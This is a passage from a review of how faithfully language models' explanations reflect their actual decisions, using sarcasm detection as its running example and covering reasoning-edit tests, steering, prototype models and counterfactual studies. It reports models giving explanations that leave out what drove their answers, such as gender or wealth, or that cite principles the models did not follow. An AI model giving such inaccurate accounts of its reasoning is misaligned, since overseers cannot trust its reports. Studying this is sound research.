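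An earlier sentence could change which reading the model favoured. After "The vending machine ate his coins", the model was more likely to take the kick literally. The early layers still retrieved some of the figurative meaning, but less than after a sentence about a dying man. Attention in roughly the fourth to eighth layers then strengthened the literal reading. When the researchers made the idiom's words draw on the other context at these layers, the interpretation shifted towards the reading that context supported.

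*Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) also found that idioms acquire their figurative meaning in early layers. Some attention components were active across several idioms, so some of this processing may be common to figurative phrases.

These findings make one common kind of explanation more credible. The explanation that a post "looks like praise but is really a complaint" implies that the model considered two readings, and networks can carry two competing readings at once. But a model can learn the fixed meaning of an idiom like "kick the bucket" as a unit, whereas it has to combine "Best airline ever" with the delay to recognize the sarcasm. A stock phrase such as "Oh great, another …" may be closer to an idiom. If a network retrieved its sarcastic meaning as soon as the phrase appeared, the network could judge the post correctly without reasoning about the writer.

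### Probing and steering for sarcasm

No published study appears to have traced a circuit for sarcasm, a connected set of components that processes a post and produces the model's judgement of whether it is sarcastic. Mahato et al. and Chen et al. each studied hidden states but did not identify which ones represent the speaker's intent.

A more direct approach is *steering*, in which researchers add a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to a model's hidden states to change its answers. The closest example concerns beliefs rather than sarcasm. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states for explicit and implicit versions of scenarios about what someone knows, and used the difference as a "think" vector. The vector for each scenario came from the other 11, so that the scenario's own details wouldn't influence its result. Steering worked best at layers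 10 to 12. For implicit scenarios in which the person's belief was true, adding the vector worsened the model's performance and subtracting it improved performance. A direction in the hidden states can therefore affect how a model answers questions about beliefs, but this doesn't show that the direction represents a belief.

A similar experiment on sarcasm would have to rule out a problem that may have affected the irony localiser: a vector computed from sarcastic and sincere posts just before the verdict could only be making the word "yes" more likely. Researchers could check this by asking a second question about the late-flight post, "Would the writer recommend this airline?" A vector that represented the writer's scorn should make "yes" more likely when the model is asked whether the post is sarcastic, but "no" more likely when it is asked the second question. A vector that only favoured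 the word "yes" would make "yes" more likely for both.

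## Whether reasoning written before the verdict produces it

A chain of thought can influence the verdict that follows it, but a model may also reach an answer as it reads the post and then write an argument for it. The reasoning is ordinary text, so researchers can investigate this by editing it and asking for the verdict again, without looking inside the network.

### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting a false step

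Lanham and colleagues used edits of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Applied to sarcasm, the method compares a model's verdicts on the same post when it is given no reasoning, its full reasoning, its reasoning cut short, and its reasoning with a false step inserted.

Suppose a model writes three sentences about the late-flight post before it answers: "The flight was late again. Passengers dislike delays. So the praise must be mocking." The researcher asks for a verdict before the first sentence and again after each of the three. To introduce the false step, the researcher replaces the second sentence with "This passenger was hoping to arrive late" and lets the model continue from there.

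The table gives invented results for two models. Each number is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", so a positive number means the model calls the post sarcastic.

| Reasoning supplied | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| First sentence | 2.1 | −0.4 |
| First two sentences | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| All three sentences | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| False second sentence | 1.8 | −2.0 |

Model A answers "yes" every time. The full reasoning raises the probability of "yes" over "no" from 88% to more than 99%, but the model reaches the same verdict without the reasoning. Model B answers "no" until it has the sentence about delays, and "no" again when that sentence is false, so its verdict depends on what it wrote.

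Model A's reasoning could still be accurate. The delay may have influenced the verdict as the network processed the post, and the model may then have written down the same consideration. In that case, the text describes how the model reached the verdict but did not produce the verdict. An unchanged verdict after the false step is also hard to interpret. The model can still read the post, so it may have detected that nothing in the post suggests a wish to arrive late. The text after the false step can help, because the model may openly correct the mistake there.

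Model B's reasoning affected its verdict but may leave out another influence, such as the phrase "best … ever". To check this, the researcher would have to reword the praise in the post while keeping the reasoning the same. The third sentence of the reasoning practically states the answer, so a model can copy the conclusion from "must be mocking" without following the argument. Cuts made before that sentence are therefore more informative.

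In a harsher version of the test, the researcher attaches the reasoning about the late flight to the early-flight post and asks for a verdict. A "yes" would mean that the model had followed the written reasoning over the post itself. A "no" would be less informative, since any careful reader would reject reasoning that gets the facts of the post wrong.

Studies of prompts for detecting sarcasm usually cover only the first two conditions, comparing accuracy with and without reasoning. Comparing accuracy alone can hide a large effect. If reasoning corrects ten verdicts in a hundred and makes ten correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the verdicts have changed.

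### Step-by-step prompts on debate posts and tweets

In *SarcasmBench*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested 11 language models on six collections of online debate posts and tweets. One prompt showed the model two labelled examples, one sarcastic and one not, chosen for their similarity to the post being judged. Another also guided the model through intermediate reasoning steps before it gave a label.

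Several models detected sarcasm better without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's average F-score was 0.684 with labelled examples alone and 0.647 with reasoning. Mistral-7B's score fell from 0.558 to 0.475, and Qwen 2-7B's from 0.531 to 0.397. Zhang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompts work poorly for sarcasm because people recognise it as a whole rather than by logical steps.

Their own results are less uniform than this. Reasoning raised the scores of both Llama models and both ChatGLM models. Llama-3-8B's average score over the six collections nearly doubled, from 0.21 to 0.41, but reasoning changed how often it answered "sarcastic" much more than how well it told sarcastic posts from sincere ones. These F-scores count only the sarcastic class, and with labelled examples alone the model hardly ever answered "sarcastic". On one collection of debate posts, it found 13% of the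 sarcasm without reasoning and 53% with it. Its accuracy with reasoning was about 52% on both debate collections, which is close to chance.

More than half of GPT-4's drop came from iSarcasmEval, a set of mostly sincere tweets labelled by the people who wrote them. With reasoning, its accuracy on these tweets fell from 79% to 66%, but the share of sarcastic tweets it found fell only from 90% to 87%. Nearly all the additional errors were therefore sincere tweets that it labelled sarcastic. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Mistral-7B and Qwen 2-7B, which missed more sarcasm both on these tweets and on the debate posts.

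Reasoning clearly affected many verdicts, but not in a consistent direction. The idea that sarcasm is grasped holistically doesn't explain why reasoning made one model more likely to call a text sarcastic and another less likely. It would also be a claim about how people recognize sarcasm, which the study didn't test.

### What the steps ask the model to do

Varying the structure of the reasoning tests the holistic idea more directly. In *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed four methods and tried them on two collections of debate posts, one collection of tweets and one collection of television dialogue.

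- **Chain of contradiction** works in a fixed order. The model identifies the sentiment on the surface, works out what the writer really means, and then compares the two.
- **Graph of cues** lets the model choose from ten cues, such as punctuation, cultural background and emotional words. It keeps adding the most useful remaining cue until it is confident enough to answer.
- **Bagging of cues** has the model judge the post several times, each time with a random selection of cues, and takes a majority vote.
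- **Tensor of cues** has the model describe the linguistic, contextual and emotional cues separately. It then combines the hidden states for the three descriptions by multiplication and feeds the result back into the model.

Only the first two are sequential. The table gives average F-scores. Unlike the scores in *SarcasmBench*, these count both labels equally, so guessing would score about 0.5.

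| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.678 | 0.733 | 0.449 | 0.432 |
| General step-by-step | 0.557 | 0.726 | 0.449 | 0.421 |
| Chain of contradiction | 0.707 | 0.747 | 0.449 | 0.413 |
| Graph of cues | 0.670 | 0.730 | 0.545 | 0.438 |
| Bagging of cues | 0.668 | 0.703 | 0.599 | 0.439 |
| Tensor of cues | – | – | 0.652 | 0.684 |

The two large models did best with chain of contradiction, which is strictly sequential. Its three specific steps raised GPT-4o's score by 3 points, while general step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 12. So working in sequence can't be what harmed GPT-4o, and the instructions about what to look for mattered more.

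The small models did best with tensor of cues, which Yao and colleagues take as support for their view that sarcasm isn't sequential. But besides a prompt, this method uses small additional layers that the researchers trained on labelled posts. The other methods received no training, so tensor of cues should beat them whether or not sarcasm is sequential. Bagging of cues is a fairer comparison, and it beat chain of contradiction by 15 points on Llama-3-8B but by less than 3 on Qwen 2-7B. However, it combined several votes, and giving chain of contradiction the same number would show how much of the difference comes from voting. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the overall comparison gives no clear answer to the question in their title.

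Even the gains on the large models were uneven. Chain of contradiction raised Claude's score on tweets from 0.751 to 0.822 but lowered its score on the larger debate collection from 0.766 to 0.732. Inoshita and Mizuno (2025) tried three of these prompts on GPT-4.1-mini in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, and none beat simply asking for the label. The plain prompt scored 0.730 on average, compared with 0.712 for chain of contradiction, 0.698 for graph of cues and 0.722 for bagging of cues.

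False alarms may be part of the reason. Yao and colleagues found that chain of contradiction, graph of cues and bagging of cues all labelled too many sincere posts as sarcastic. The models reacted too strongly to exaggeration, negative information and harsh words. Telling a model to look for a hidden meaning may lead it to infer one from a sincere post.

Yao and colleagues also came close to testing whether a particular kind of reasoning matters. They told the models to ignore one type of cue, for instance by instructing them to use emotional and contextual cues but no linguistic information. With graph of cues, this made almost no difference to Claude's score, which was 0.730 with every cue available and between 0.728 and 0.732 when it had to ignore one type. With bagging of cues, telling Claude to ignore linguistic cues lowered its score from 0.703 to 0.503.

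The graph-of-cues result could mean that no single type of cue was necessary. It could also mean that Claude kept using the forbidden cues without writing about them, since an instruction can control what a model writes but not what its hidden states contain. Cutting the relevant sentences out of finished reasoning has the same limitation, because the model can still find the cue in the post.

Chain of contradiction makes it easy for a reader to check whether the verdict follows from the reasoning, because its last step states a rule: if the surface sentiment and the true intention don't match, the post is probably sarcastic. If a model writes that the airline post is positive on the surface and a complaint underneath, and then answers "not sarcastic", the verdict doesn't follow. The difficult part is the second step, where the model has to decide what the writer means. Once the model has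 written "the passenger is complaining", it has nearly given its verdict, and the text doesn't show how it reached that sentence.

### Prompts that supply a theory of meaning

Some prompts also give the model a theory to reason with. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) summarised Grice's theory in the prompt and asked models to reason in line with it. They tested six models on 520 multiple-choice questions about implied meaning, including 125 about irony. In one irony question, two children are fighting in the back of a car, their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here," and the model has to choose what he meant.

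The table gives the share of irony questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Answer only | General step-by-step | Gricean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The Gricean prompt brought GPT-4o to human level on irony. GPT-4o answered only seven or eight more questions correctly with it than with general step-by-step reasoning, but every model gained, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. A summary of relevance theory, Sperber and Wilson's later account of meaning, worked equally well for GPT-4o on irony.

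Sato and colleagues then checked whether any impressive-sounding theory would work. They invented "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory", in which a remark's meaning depends mainly on how far apart the speaker and listener are. For example, anything said within 50 centimetres is a command. Across all 520 questions, GPT-4o scored about the same whether the prompt merely named this theory (0.900) or Grice's (0.902). A full summary of Grice's theory raised the score to 0.940, so its content did seem to help.

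The full description of the invented theory works rather like a false step. A model that derived its answers from the theory should do badly, because distance gives no clue to whether the father in the car is being ironic. GPT-4o scored 0.869 with this description, compared with 0.877 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 0.842 for answering straight away, so its answers must mostly have come from something other than the theory. Phi-4 was more easily misled, falling to 0.678 from 0.775 with ordinary reasoning. GPT-4o's reasoning would be unfaithful only if it wrote about distance and then chose the sensible answer anyway, and these figures don't show whether it did that or openly set the theory aside.

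Reasoning helped GPT-4o much more here than on the sarcasm collections, and the choice of questions may be one reason. Sato and colleagues selected types of question that involve non-literal meaning. In their summary of Grice, they tell the model that when a remark seems to break a conversational rule, the speaker "must mean something more or different than the literal meaning". This is good advice when the literal answer is wrong, but on a collection in which half the posts are sincere, it could lead the model to label some of those posts sarcastic.

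The same doubt applies to pragmatic metacognitive prompting, the "stepwise" prompt in *Nek Minit*, whose large gains came from texts that were all sarcastic.

Most of these comparisons also use models from 2024. Newer models often reason before answering without being told to, so an instruction to think step by step may affect them less than it affected GPT-4o.

### Calculating the verdict from separate scores

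Another approach is to build a system in which the explanation has a defined role in the decision. Inoshita and Mizuno's system, called WM-SAR, splits the judgement into parts and uses a formula to combine them. Separate calls to a language model do the following:

- rate how favourable the words are if taken literally, from −1 to 1 (*M*)
- invent a likely situation in which someone would write the post
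- rate how people would normally evaluate that situation, from −1 to 1 (*E*)
- rate how well the post fits a sarcastic intention, from 0 to 1 (*T*)

The system then calculates the discrepancy *D* = *M* − *E* and checks whether *M* and *E* have opposite signs. For the late-flight post, the model might rate the words at 0.9 and the situation at −0.6, which gives a discrepancy of 1.5 and opposite signs. For the early-flight post, it might rate them at 0.9 and 0.5, which gives a discrepancy of 0.4 and matching signs.

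A logistic regression turns these values into a probability. It multiplies each value by a weight learned from labelled posts, adds the results and a constant to get a total *s*, and calculates

P(sarcastic) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*)).

This last stage is fully open to inspection. Anyone can change *T* from 0.1 to 0.9, repeat the calculation and see how this affects the verdict. The numbers do produce the verdict, because it is calculated from them alone.

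How the language model chooses the numbers remains opaque. This matters most for *T*, because rating how well a post fits a sarcastic intention is close to judging whether it is sarcastic. Accuracy dropped most when Inoshita and Mizuno removed *T*, and values derived from it had the largest weights. To a considerable extent, then, the system gets its verdict from the language model and adjusts it.

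The model also writes a reason for each rating, but the formula doesn't use these reasons, so the reason for a high *T* is a self-explanation like any other.

The discrepancy between words and situation plays a smaller part in WM-SAR than its design suggests. Inoshita and Mizuno define sarcasm as a reversal of sign between *M* and *E*, but the signs differed in only 24.5% of the posts that WM-SAR classified correctly and 28.6% of those it got wrong. About half the posts in the three collections they used are sarcastic, so even if every post with opposite signs were sarcastic, the system would have found no reversal in roughly half of the sarcastic ones.

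The weights are also harder to interpret than they seem. The regression receives the three basic ratings and about twenty values calculated from them, including both *T* − *D* and *D* − *T*. Inoshita and Mizuno take the positive weight on *T* − *D* and the negative weight on *D* − *T* as a sign that intention has to outweigh discrepancy. But *D* − *T* is *T* − *D* with its sign reversed, so the two weights express the same relationship. Researchers would learn more by changing one of the basic ratings and measuring the total effect.

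The separate scores can help an engineer diagnose the system's mistakes. For example, the system called this post sincere, although the dataset labels it sarcastic: "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness." The model rated both the words and the situation at 0.8, so the discrepancy was zero, and it rated sarcastic intention at only 0.1. An engineer can see from these scores that the system had no information suggesting anything unpleasant about the publication. Better context might have helped, but different weights probably wouldn't have.

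WM-SAR's average F-score was 0.750, compared with 0.730 for GPT-4.1-mini on its own. This small lead amounts to about four posts on the smallest test set, which has around 200. WM-SAR also learned its weights and its threshold for "sarcastic" from labelled data that the plain model did not receive, so the gain may come partly from that data rather than from the division into steps. WM-SAR takes about 7.7 seconds per post, compared with 0.9 for the plain model.

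### Deciding by similarity to earlier posts

*Prototype networks* classify a text by comparing it with a small set of learned reference points, called prototypes, and explain the verdict by showing training texts that match those prototypes. In *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection*, Wen and Rezapour (2026) built one with 20 prototypes for sarcastic comments and 20 for sincere ones.

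A language model first turns the comment into a list of numbers, *e*. The network then measures the distance between *e* and each prototype *p*, and converts it into a similarity score. Leaving out a tiny constant, the score is

exp(−‖*e* − *p*‖² / *σ*²),

where *σ* controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. If *σ*² is 2, a prototype at a squared distance of 1 gets a score of 0.61, and one at a squared distance of 4 gets 0.14. The last layer gives each score a weight and adds them up to reach the verdict.

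Wen and Rezapour make the prototypes readable by replacing each one with the nearest comment from the training data. For the airline post, the system might display an earlier complaint about a cancelled train. This comment's similarity to the post is part of the calculation, so it isn't an explanation made up afterward. Removing that prototype would change the total by a known amount.

The system doesn't show why the language model places two comments close together. In the published examples, the displayed comments tend to share the input's topic. For instance, the system matches one comment with others expressing doubt that government rules on cigarettes and drugs work. But comments on the same topic don't necessarily share a sarcastic intention. The two airline posts have the same topic and nearly the same words, so they could easily match the same prototypes. The network could separate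 them only if changing "late" to "early" moved the post far enough in the model's hidden states, and the displayed comments might not make clear why it did.

The display is also incomplete, because the network uses a second set of prototypes for sentiment. It compares a comment's explicit sentiment words with the rest of the text, and training encourages it to treat the two as opposed when the comment is sarcastic. This part improved the results by up to three points, but Wen and Rezapour give no examples of explanations based on it. They use case studies to assess how well the explanations represent the model's true reasoning, and the displayed comments in these look sensible. A stronger test would remove the displayed prototypes and check whether the verdict changes more than it does when other prototypes are removed.

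### Rewarding separate steps of reasoning

In both of those systems, a formula links the explanation to the verdict. *Sarcasm-R1* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the reasoning in ordinary language and uses training to improve it. The model writes a linguistic step, a contextual step and an emotional step before it answers. In one example, someone reports a possible sprained ankle and adds, "My Tuesday has been going so swimmingly." The model explains the idiom in the linguistic step, explains why a sprained ankle is a nuisance in the contextual step, and points out the contrast between the injury and the cheerful words in the emotional step.

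During training, the model writes several answers to the same post. Each answer earns rewards for a correct verdict, for the right format and for the quality of each of the three steps. The training method compares the rewards within the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four answers earn 1, 2, 2 and 3 points, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. The best answer has an advantage of 1.4, the worst has −1.4, and the other two have 0. Training makes answers like the best one more likely and answers like the worst one less likely.

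Separate reward models score the linguistic, contextual and emotional steps. They were trained on examples of good reasoning that GPT-4o wrote after being told whether each post was sarcastic. As with the FLUTE explanations, the examples therefore justify a known label. They are also long, with the three steps together averaging more than 200 words for one set of tweets that average 17.

Rewarding correct verdicts may make the reasoning useful, because training reinforces text that leads to the right answer. But a model that recognises the sarcasm at once and then writes three convincing steps earns the same reward as one that needs the steps to find it. The reward models compare the reasoning with the post, but no part of the reward measures whether the verdict depends on the reasoning.

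Yang and colleagues report that their system beats earlier methods in most cases, and they conclude from ablation experiments that emotional reversal is central to detecting sarcasm. Removing a reward or a step from training can show that the system learns less well without it, but not that the emotional step decided the verdict on the ankle post.

Researchers can edit all three steps of that answer. They could delete the sentence about the contrast, or replace it with the claim that the writer was glad to miss a sports class, and then ask the model for its verdict again. Repeating this over many posts would show how often the verdict depends on the emotional step, and whether training with step rewards strengthens that dependence.

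## Whether an explanation predicts the model's other verdicts

Researchers can also keep the explanation the same and change the post. If a model explains that the late-flight post is sarcastic because the flight was late, an observer should expect its verdict to change to "no" when researchers replace "late" with "early".

*Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation helps an observer make predictions of this kind. The observer, who can be a person or another language model, predicts twice. The observer first sees the late-flight post, the model's "yes" and the early-flight post, and predicts the model's verdict on the early flight. The observer then reads the explanation and predicts again. The first prediction is necessary because a sensible observer would often be right without the explanation.

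In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement between the two rounds. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, then

gain = *A*(with explanation) − *A*(without explanation)

normalised gain = gain / [1 − *A*(without explanation)].

Suppose an observer predicts a model's verdicts on 200 altered posts, and gets 140 right without explanations and 155 right with them. Accuracy rises from 70% to 77.5%, a gain of 7.5 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 7.5 / 30, or 25%. An observer who started at 90% would need only 2.5 points for the same normalised gain. A negative normalised gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

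### Gains across seven tasks

Six of the seven tasks used tables of records, all real except for a synthetic set about employees. The models had to predict, for example, whether a patient had diabetes, whether an employee would soon leave or whether a person earned more than $50,000. Mayne and colleagues took the altered inputs from the same tables, choosing records that differed in at most two features and had a mix of true outcomes. The seventh task presented moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, which the researchers altered by changing the number of people of each type. They used 1,000 pairs per task and five language models as observers.

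Explanations from all 18 models helped on average. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
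| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 7.5 | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

Larger models did not always explain themselves better. The normalised gain rose with each increase in size among the six Qwen models, but the best Gemma model had four billion parameters, and the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves poorly and that size matters little beyond a modest level of ability. Letting a model reason for longer also had little effect.

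The average normalised gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from several of the smaller models made the observers' predictions worse. The researchers also tried questions about social stereotypes, for which a language model wrote the altered versions. The normalised gain there was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Sarcastic posts resemble the moral dilemmas and stereotype questions more than they resemble medical records, because the model has to interpret what people do and say. The gains for sarcasm could therefore be well below the average, although both tasks also involve social bias, which may be what lowered the scores.

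### What the observers learned

An explanation might help only by teaching the observer something about diabetes, so Mayne and colleagues also tried explanations from other models. With these, the normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, the largest drop, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma models, the smallest. Explanations from other models therefore provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

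In one case from the remaining tenth, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's cited low pay, junior position, age and education. The researchers then changed the employee's description to include more education and a longer time at the company. GPT-5.2 changed its answer, but Claude did not. All five observers predicted both responses correctly when they saw each model's own explanation, and incorrectly when the researchers swapped the explanations.

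This is good evidence that some explanations contain information specific to the model. But each borrowed explanation accounts for another model's answer, and its writer had no other information about the model under test. An outsider who had studied many of that model's answers might do better.

The observers' own habits also affect the gain. When a model's answer stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Mayne and colleagues rightly see this as correcting a bias, but an explanation could do that simply by making the answer sound firm. The two observers that predicted best without explanations gained only about five points from them, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

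All five observers were wrong after reading 5.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's explanations, the lowest rate among ten models. The highest was 15.1%, for the smallest Qwen model. Some observers may already have been wrong before reading the explanation, so the explanations may not have caused every error.

In one such case, a car with failed brakes could go straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounded reasonable and fitted the first choice, but it can't have decided both choices.

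*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that open-ended explanations from two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, did not help the observers for either model. After further training, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The study suggests that its different mix of tasks may explain why its results were less favourable than Mayne and colleagues'.

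### What "pragmatic" means in the study of factual questions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested explanations with what they call pragmatic perturbations. The term describes how they altered the questions, not what the models had to judge. The models answered yes-or-no questions of fact from a collection called StrategyQA, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Hong and Roth then altered the questions in four ways, which they link to Grice's rules about being informative, truthful, relevant and clear:

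- They reversed an assumption, for instance by asking whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the sea if the sea level were 4,000 metres higher.
- They replaced a key term with a synonym or a broader term.
- They made a word such as "all" or "some" stronger or weaker.
- They added background facts to the question.

None of these changes introduces sarcasm, and the questions don't ask what a speaker means. Hong and Roth list speaker intent among the things their method may not cover. Despite its vocabulary, then, their study is evidence about explanations of factual answers.

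Two language models, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1, acted as observers. Explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. But the observers could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as an error. In one condition, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy rose from 33% to 56% when it received GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. Most of that gain came from guessing more often. GPT-4.1 attempted 39% of the predictions without the reasoning and 66% with it, while its accuracy on those attempts hardly changed, from 84% to 85%.

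The 28 human observers had to answer every time. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, and practice could account for some of that gain because the explanations came in the second half of the study. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, so such explanations could lead people to rely on a model whose behaviour they still can't predict.

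Reversing an assumption is the change most like replacing "late" with "early". When an assumption was reversed, participants correctly predicted the model's answer 36% of the time without explanations and 40% of the time with them, both worse than a coin toss. Some of their comments suggest they went wrong because the explanation supported the original answer but did not mention the condition that had changed. Others gave up a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred how the model would answer about police officers.

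### Explanations that rewrite the input

Researchers can also ask the model to edit the input so that it would give the opposite verdict. The edited input is a *self-generated counterfactual*. For the late-flight post, the model might replace "late" with "early". The researchers then submit the edited post in a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answer. The edit is *valid* if the verdict flips.

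A useful edit is also small. If the model rewrote the whole post as a thank-you letter to the crew, the verdict would probably become "no", but nobody would learn whether the delay had mattered. If it changed "Thirty minutes late" to "Twenty minutes late", the edit would be small but the verdict would probably stay the same.

To find out how small an edit could have been, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used three tasks with so few possible inputs that they could test them all. The income task, for example, combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education, which makes 1,920 cases. The researchers obtained each model's answer to every case, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. They could then calculate

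excess distance = distance to the model's edit − distance to the nearest case with the opposite answer.

Both distances are measured from the original case. The result is 0 if the model found the smallest possible edit, and at most 1, the distance between the two most different cases.

When the researchers asked only for an edit that would flip the answer, the seven models usually made one that was far larger than needed. The edits by OpenAI's o3 flipped its answer every time, but their average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available.

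When asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of valid edits fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest possible edit 15% of the time with this instruction and 3% without it. More capable models generally did no better, nor did those with built-in reasoning.

In this earlier study, Mayne and colleagues also looked for the cause of the failures. The stronger models could compare distances almost perfectly, so arithmetic wasn't the main problem. The models' answers also didn't vary enough to explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed edits failed with every wording. In 30 samples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B, they found no attempt to predict its own answer to the edited case. Telling the model to make such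 predictions raised its share of valid edits only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation.

Sarcastic posts don't form a complete list like this, so nobody can identify the smallest edit that would flip the verdict. Researchers can still check whether a given edit flips it and how much of the original text the edit keeps. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten Llama and Qwen models, with about one billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on judging whether film reviews were positive or negative and whether one sentence follows from another.

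Larger models were better at flipping their own answers, and their success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The edits generally stayed close to the original text. These results look more encouraging than those for house prices and heart disease, but the two studies measured different things. An edit that keeps most of a review may still change more than it needs to. The studies also covered different ranges of model size, and the smallest model in the earlier one had 27 billion parameters.

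Film reviews may also be easier because a model can edit them without self-knowledge. Changing "terrible" to "great" would reverse almost any competent model's verdict on a review, so a model can choose this edit from general knowledge of reviews. The same is true of changing "late" to "early". If the verdict flips, the delay mattered, but the model may only have predicted what would matter to a typical reader.

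Kalyvas and colleagues also checked how many of the edits were in passages that people had marked as evidence. One prompt told the models to name the key evidence before editing it. With that prompt, the edits matched the human markings better but flipped the verdict less often. A prompt for sarcasm that first asked for the clash between words and situation could likewise produce edits that look sensible to a reader but miss what the model relies on.

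### Concepts that models mention and concepts that matter

When a model edits its own input, it tests only the change it chose. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead changed or removed each concept in a question in turn, and compared the effects on the model's answers with what its explanations mentioned. A *concept* is a meaningful part of the input, such as a job applicant's age, rather than a single word.

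In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman to the man 74% of the time and cited age, skills and character as its reasons. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender in either version.

To measure a concept's effect, Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to the original question and 50 to each altered one. If *p* is the original probability of an answer and *q* is its probability after the change, the effect is

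Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. If there are several altered versions, the effect is the average over them. Suppose a model calls the late-flight post sarcastic 90% of the time and the early-flight post 20% of the time. The effect of the change is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. If deleting "again" lowers the figure only from 90% to 88%, the effect is about 0.002.

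The researchers then counted how often the explanations implied that each concept had mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these counts and the sizes of the concepts' effects. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly mention the concepts with large effects, and negative if they mostly mention the ones with small effects.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which of them was generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that the question couldn't be settled, and explained that the men's tasks were ambiguous. But it often chose one of the men when the researchers removed the information about wealth. Its explanations always mentioned the tasks, which had an effect of 0.03, and never mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. Its score for this question was −0.34. The explanations were reasonable as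 comments on the question, but they left out the main reason the model declined to choose.

On 30 questions about social stereotypes, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. With such small samples, the plausible ranges overlap widely, so the study doesn't establish which model is most faithful. It is more informative about what explanations leave out. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it.

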